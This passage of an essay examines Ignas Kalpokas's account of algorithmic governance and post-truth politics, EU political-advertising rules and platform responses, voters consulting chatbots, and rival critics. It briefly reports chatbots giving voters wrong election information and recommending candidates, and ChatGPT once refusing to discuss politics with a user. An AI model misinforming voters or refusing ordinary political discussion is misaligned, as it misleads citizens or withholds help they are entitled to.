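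A stronger reply would separate analytics firms from large platforms, a distinction that their single term "data intermediary" tends to hide. An analytics firm is much like a pollster, because a party that distrusts its advice can hire another firm. A large platform, unlike a pollster, also controls whether the party's message reaches people, and the party can't easily find another platform with the same users. The claim that politicians have lost power to intermediaries is therefore much more convincing for platforms than for analytics firms.

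### Can law restrain the intermediaries?

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024), on the transparency and targeting of political advertising, has applied in full since 10 October 2025. According to the European Commission, it requires political advertisements to carry a clear label and state who paid for them and how much they cost.

The rules on targeting limit how political advertising can be personalised. MEMO 98's *[TTPA] Transparency and Targeting of Political Advertising*, a summary by a Slovak media-monitoring group, explains that online advertisers can use personal data only if they collected it from the person concerned and that person gave explicit and separate consent to its use for political advertising. They can't use minors' data or build profiles from sensitive data such as ethnic origin or political opinions.

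The two largest sellers of online advertising left the EU market for political advertisements instead of complying. Kroeber-Riel (2024), in *An update on political advertising in the European Union*, announced that Google would stop serving political advertisements in the EU before the rules took effect. Meta announced the same decision for Facebook and Instagram, effective from 6 October 2025, in *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025). It blamed unworkable requirements and legal uncertainty, and called the law "another threat to the principles of personalized advertising". Politicians can still post on Meta's platforms but can't pay to reach more people.

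So law can restrain intermediaries, and more severely than Kalpokas's account suggests. But the EU wanted political advertisements to be transparent, and two private companies responded to its rules by refusing to carry any. Their decision determined how the rules affected nearly every campaign in Europe.

Hungary's parliamentary election of 12 April 2026 gave an early indication of the ban's effects. Political Capital (2026), a Hungarian research organisation, found that most political advertisements disappeared after the ban, but that some still got through the platforms' filters and reached substantial audiences. According to Political Capital figures reported in SeeCheck's *The Consequences of Meta's Political Ad Ban*, 14 candidates of the governing party, Fidesz, placed 181 political advertisements on Facebook in January 2026, and Meta identified and removed only 19. These figures don't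 show that Meta missed nine in ten political advertisements overall, because other candidates may have stopped trying to place them.

Liberties (2026), a European civil-liberties group, concluded that the ban had not reduced attempts to influence voters online. Campaigns turned to undeclared advertisements, proxy pages, coordinated fake accounts and paid influencers. Both organisations could be right, since there may be fewer advertisements overall while those that remain are harder to trace.

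The ban may also have made competition fairer. AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, points to a correlation between parties' share of advertising spending and their share of the vote, and suggests that a properly enforced ban would reduce the advantage of rich parties. The correlation is weak evidence for this, because popular parties find it easier to raise money.

### Voters who ask chatbots

These rules cover paid messages that campaigns send to voters. Some voters now ask AI chatbots about elections, a later development that Kalpokas did not claim in 2019 or 2021. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll of 2,140 American adults from late September 2026. Twenty-one per cent had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot, and 10 per cent to decide whom to vote for. AP-NORC describes this as few people.

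NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes how Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT. He had it list the races, told it his political beliefs and raised the issues that mattered to him. Using a chatbot this way is much closer to participation than having a platform measure his clicks, because he chose the questions and could object to the answers. Rafael Batista, who studies the effects of AI on society, told NPR that a chatbot might still select information that favours a user's existing leanings: "So you leave more confident, without necessarily learning more about the world."

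The company behind the chatbot is also a new intermediary, and Kalpokas's three questions apply to it with little change. Batista notes that AI companies don't disclose how they train their commercial models or how those models choose sources. McQue (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that chatbots have given voters wrong information about voting and have recommended candidates. Johnson also mentioned that ChatGPT had once refused to discuss politics with him. Each chatbot user sees only their own refusal, while all of a newspaper's readers could see that it had stopped covering an election.

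## Whether democracy can adapt: Kalpokas and other critics

Kalpokas's bleakest argument about democracy is that rivalry between politicians spreads post-truth. This would hold even if there were nothing wrong with how platforms operate. Once one politician gains from post-truth, the others have to follow if they want to win. Near the end of *Joy to the World*, Kalpokas adds that they then have to outdo each other, because outlandish claims no longer attract notice when everybody makes them.

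He gives the example of trolling, mocking or provoking people online for effect, where this has already become normal. Drawing on work by J. Hannan, he describes politicians trolling each other and citizens trolling politicians, while commentators and the public judge how well they do it. A politician who refuses to troll loses attention and fails at something people now expect of politicians.

Abstaining would be irrational if making things up helped a candidate whatever the rival did. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two candidates would each get 50 per cent if both kept to the facts, and that a candidate who makes things up takes 4 points from the other. If only one does it, that candidate wins by 54 to 46. If both do it, they get 50 each. In either case, making things up gains a candidate 4 points, so both do it.

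Now suppose some voters object to fabrication, and a candidate who makes things up loses 10 points because those supporters stay at home. A candidate who is alone in making things up now loses by 44 to 46, so keeping to the facts is the better strategy. The penalty has to be more than 8 points to deter fabrication, because taking 4 points from a rival changes the margin by 8.

So the spiral depends on voters not punishing false claims much. Kalpokas assumes they won't, because in his account they have stopped caring about the truth. The persuasion experiments suggest instead that voters can't easily check claims. If so, the outlook is somewhat more hopeful, because opponents and journalists can make false claims easier to spot, whereas it is hard to see how anyone could make voters care.

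The escalation is also less certain than it sounds. Kalpokas thinks outlandish claims work partly as signals of where a candidate stands. If every candidate makes them, voters learn very little from them, and someone who speaks plainly may stand out. His wording wavers too. He writes that things "can all easily end in a slippery slope", but a sentence later he writes "if (when)" about political debate filling up with trolls.

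### Neglected voices and pleasant falsehoods

Earlier in the article, Kalpokas warns against thinking of post-truth politics only in terms of "doom and gloom". He expects some neglected points of view to get attention, but adds that this may also bring up issues that people had neglected for good reason, such as their "bearing no relation to reality whatsoever".

Patients whose doctors wrongly dismissed their illness could benefit from this change, and so could people who believe that phone masts spread infections. The public can listen to the patients without also acting on the phone mast theory only if it can tell which group is right. The benefit Kalpokas describes therefore depends on the distinction between truth and falsehood, which he thinks is disappearing.

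Kalpokas also defends pleasing content on health grounds. He starts from homeostasis, the self-regulation by which a body keeps its temperature steady, for example. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio extends the idea in humans to regulation that lets people flourish and project their lives into the future. Damasio also describes feelings as produced jointly by body and brain, and as affecting both. Kalpokas infers that people physically need pleasure and that positive feelings improve bodily functions as well as mental well-being. Since post-truth gives pleasure, he concludes that it supports "an at least perceived mental quality of life" and, through it, a better bodily one. He insists that this is more than "mere decadent hedonism".

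It is reasonable to think that moods affect health, but Kalpokas's argument runs into trouble when it moves from good feelings in general to those produced by false claims. Feelings help to regulate life because they usually reflect how we are doing. A drug that takes away hunger doesn't feed anyone. Similarly, a false claim about a cure may comfort a patient today but keep her away from the hospital until it is too late, which fails Damasio's own forward-looking standard.

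Kalpokas also says that post-truth politicians appeal to fears and insecurities, among other things. If pleasant feelings improve health, frightening people presumably damages it, and he gives no measurements to show which effect is larger.

Even a real gain in well-being would not show that comforting false beliefs are good for democracy, because voters make decisions for other people. A voter comforted by a false report that the river is clean helps decide what everyone downstream will drink. The argument does explain why people resist corrections, since giving up a comforting belief means losing something. Politicians who want to keep to the facts may have to offer voters some other satisfaction.

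### Love as resistance

In *Conclusion/Manifesto*, the last chapter of *Algorithmic Governance*, Kalpokas (2019) argues that algorithmic governance turns people into resources to be used with maximum efficiency. He traces this to "anthropocentrism gone wrong", which seems to mean that people who treated everything around them as a resource ended up as one themselves. After considering some "false leads", he proposes love as "the closest thing to an emancipatory strategy available", because it would restore care and repair the balance between people, technology and nature.

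According to Žekevičius, Kalpokas thinks this love for people and their surroundings may be the only truly radical act left in a world that has grown numb. His wish that programmers write code out of love, rather than to optimise, could be more practical than it sounds. For example, a news feed written this way might stop at midnight so that the reader can sleep, even if she would have kept scrolling.

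But somebody has to decide that she needs sleep. Parents who love their children make decisions for them all the time. Love might likewise improve the motives of the people who write a platform's code without giving anyone else a say in it, leaving the platform just as unaccountable to its users as one built out of greed.

Žekevičius doubted that companies would be interested, because they would first have to find a way to profit from love and other kinds of human closeness that business had so far failed to exploit. Companies now sell subscriptions to AI companions, so they may have found a way, though not in the spirit Kalpokas intended. The objection is a strong argument against relying on companies' goodwill. It has less force against public broadcasters, universities or cooperatives, which could commission software for purposes other than profit. Governments can also impose duties on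 companies, though companies may respond unpredictably, as they did to the EU's advertising rules.

Žekevičius complains in the review that Kalpokas's own view is hard to make out. This complaint applies more to the diagnosis than to the remedy, since Žekevičius treats the proposal about love as Kalpokas's own.

Relying on human rights would be a more familiar remedy, but in the chapter on rights and legitimacy Kalpokas holds that it is "no longer reasonable" to judge algorithmic governance by human rights if one accepts posthumanism. He still compares algorithmic governance with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights to show which familiar assumptions have become questionable.

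This makes his position harder to act on, because love, unlike a right, can't be enforced in court. He may only mean that rights can't be the deepest justification for criticising technology. In that case citizens could still use rights in court, and saying so would barely weaken his argument.

### AI as a decision

By 2025, Kalpokas was asking for something closer to ordinary politics. In *Conclusions*, the final chapter of *Societies at an AI Crossroads*, he and Kalpokienė argue that people increasingly describe technological progress as inevitable and good for everyone, and so leave out moral deliberation. A "crossroads" is a point at which a society could take a different path. If nobody notices it, society defaults to what is efficient, and whatever is technically possible starts to look compulsory. A school that buys a tutoring system because neighbouring schools have one, for instance,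 has made a decision about education without discussing it.

"AI is always a decision," Kalpokas says in *A Book by VMU Researchers on Societies at an AI Crossroads*, Vytautas Magnus University's announcement of the book. He adds that it is important not to give in to inertia.

The book covers education, creativity, digital heritage, AI persons, work, transhumanism, war and the colonisation of space, but has no chapter on democracy. Kalpokas and Kalpokienė want readers to recognise where societies have choices and to make those choices according to their values, including when they regulate technology. This advice is useful, but it falls well short of a programme of democratic reform, which would have to specify which bodies make the choices, who is entitled to take part and how mistakes can be reversed.

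Kalpokas and Kalpokienė are still worried about the present course, which they conclude favours dominant interests and makes it ever harder to resist, or even to notice that there are alternatives. In 2019 Kalpokas wanted people to care differently about each other and their surroundings. The main change is that he now also wants them to decide things together.

### Who makes the collective choice?

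If Kalpokas's earlier work is right, democracies may not be able to adapt. In their 2021 article, Kalpokas and Kalpokienė wrote that the structuring of social life had changed from a human endeavour to "one dominated by the digital", and that agency is "never fully (even never primarily)" with political actors. According to the publisher's description of Kalpokas's *Malleable, Digital, and Posthuman*, even collective identities have become malleable and open to constant testing.

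In a hypothetical town, residents are voting on whether police may use facial recognition cameras. For the past month, some have seen stories about missing children and others have seen stories about wrongful arrests. Software chose the stories after sorting residents into groups by what they were likely to read. It is unclear how much the result reflects a choice the residents made together and how much it reflects the sorting.

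A posthumanist can reply that no group of people ever made a choice by itself. A parliament can't decide anything without printed bills, rules of procedure, clerks, microphones and a way of counting votes. Kalpokas himself says that the self has always been malleable and that the human-centred view of the world was always wrong. For him, the new development is how automated data collection has changed these old conditions. If agency was already shared in this way when parliaments abolished child labour and gave women the vote, then shared agency doesn't make collective choice impossible.

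Žekevičius thought Kalpokas's refusal to put either humans or algorithms wholly in charge was the greatest epistemological strength of *Algorithmic Governance*. On this view, people and machines produce collective choices together when they are well arranged, and democrats should concentrate on how to arrange them.

This is a good answer to anyone who says that nobody really chooses. But it doesn't explain why the residents should vote on the cameras while the cameras and servers, which also have agency in Kalpokas's sense, should not. The simplest explanation is that the residents have to live with the decision and can be wronged by it, which gives them a right to vote whether or not they are the only cause of the result. Kalpokas could accept this without going back to the self-sufficient individual, but he would be readmitting something close to a human right. He might also want to protect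 rivers and animals, and a person would still have to speak for them.

The divided public is a harder problem. People can vote the same way for different reasons, but they need to understand the question in the same way, and the people who signed the fuel-tax petition did not. A town voting on cameras would need a common occasion, such as a public hearing or a televised debate, where everyone heard the same proposal and the case against it. Kalpokas's call to recognise choices would be much stronger if he said where people should make them.

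### How other critics differ

Other writers are more specific about whom to blame or what to do. Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) is about companies that make money by predicting and steering behaviour. In *Why AI Undermines Democracy and What To Do About It* (2024), the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh examines the principles liberal democracies rest on. Eran Fisher's *Personalisation and the Libertarian Roots of Populism* (2025) compares a technology with a political ideology. The data scientist Nathan Sanders and the security technologist Bruce Schneier argue more hopefully in *Rewiring Democracy* (2025) that AI can also strengthen democratic government.

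| Critic | What is damaged | Who is responsible | What should be done |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kalpokas | Shared discussion and accountable politics | Platforms, competing politicians and willing audiences together | Love, and later the recognition that AI involves choices |
| Zuboff | People's freedom to decide their own future, and democracy with it | Companies that profit from predicting behaviour | Laws against the business model itself |
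| Coeckelbergh | Freedom and equality | Those who develop and use AI as they do now | More democratic technology, new institutions, renewed education and culture |
| Fisher | The ability to reflect on what one wants | The technology industry and its libertarian ideas | No programme |
| Sanders and Schneier | The balance of power, if a few control AI | Companies and governments that use AI to concentrate power | Regulation, publicly developed AI, and careful use of AI in government |

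In the introduction to an episode of *Black Box*, the Algorithmic Governance Research Network podcast on which Kalpokas discussed his 2019 book, Tereza Østbø Kuldova summed up Zuboff's surveillance capitalism as an age in which "futures are monetized". Zuboff insists that companies invented this way of doing business and that digital technology didn't require it. Kalpokas agreed with Zuboff on this in 2025. But she defends a person's right to decide their own future, while he thinks people never had sole control over it.

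Zuboff's account is more useful to a legislator because it identifies an industry to regulate. Kalpokas better explains why voters and politicians go along with that industry, since voters enjoy what they see and politicians fear losing to each other.

Coeckelbergh argues that AI, as currently developed and used, weakens liberal democracies and helps totalitarian regimes. He wants to "revamp humanism for the 21st century", whereas Kalpokas thinks a human-centred outlook caused much of the trouble. The disagreement matters because Coeckelbergh's humanism includes equality, a standard that applies even where personalised messages persuade hardly anyone. If a campaign's model predicts that some people won't vote, the campaign may never contact them or ask what they need. Those people can object that they were treated unequally, even though nobody manipulated them.

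Fisher comes closest to Kalpokas's subject. He argues that personalisation and populism both promise to find out what people really want, and both treat critical reflection as an obstacle. In his main example, Reed Hastings, then chief executive of Netflix, said in 2016 that he hoped the service would one day show each viewer exactly the right film for their mood. Fisher argues that this appeals to people because it relieves them of the work of wanting, by which he means examining an impulse and perhaps rejecting it before acting on it.

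Fisher takes his method from Steven Shapin and Simon Schaffer's history of a seventeenth-century dispute over air-pump experiments, in which Robert Boyle and Thomas Hobbes were also arguing about political authority. Boyle wanted a community of witnesses to establish facts, much as a constitutional monarchy divides power, while Hobbes wanted certainty in science and an unquestioned sovereign in politics. Fisher looks for a similar affinity between personalisation and populism. He says his argument is "neither causal nor historical", and his evidence, one executive's sales pitch, could hardly support a causal claim.

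Fisher helps to explain what people lose when software anticipates their choices, which is hard to do if self-mastery was always an illusion, as Kalpokas believes. Fisher grants that outside pressures and inner drives can shape the will, as Enlightenment thinkers helped to uncover, and he thinks this is why people have to examine their wants. The loss is the interval between an impulse and a decision, which people can value without believing that they are the sole authors of their choices. The interval also gives a better reason to distrust pleasing content than any claim about health, because a voter can be pleased without having decided anything.

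He also sees a contradiction in populists who reject experts but now rely on data scientists and on the owners of the largest platforms, several of whom stood near Donald Trump at his inauguration in January 2025. Some of the power to choose for the public has passed from the old editors and curators to the people who own the ranking software.

Sanders and Schneier think AI's effect depends largely on who uses it and for what. The carer whose reading habits reveal her worries to a campaign could instead use AI to find out who is responsible for care costs and write to that person. She would then be taking part in politics deliberately, unlike the measured citizen Kalpokas describes. Publicly developed AI would also make her less dependent on a company whose methods she can't inspect.

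Politicians would have to pass these reforms, and those who owe their seats to the present system may not want to. Kalpokas's competitive spiral is a reason to expect this reluctance, since no party gains by giving up an effective technique while its rivals keep it. A law that binds all parties at once avoids this problem, because no party has to give up the technique alone.
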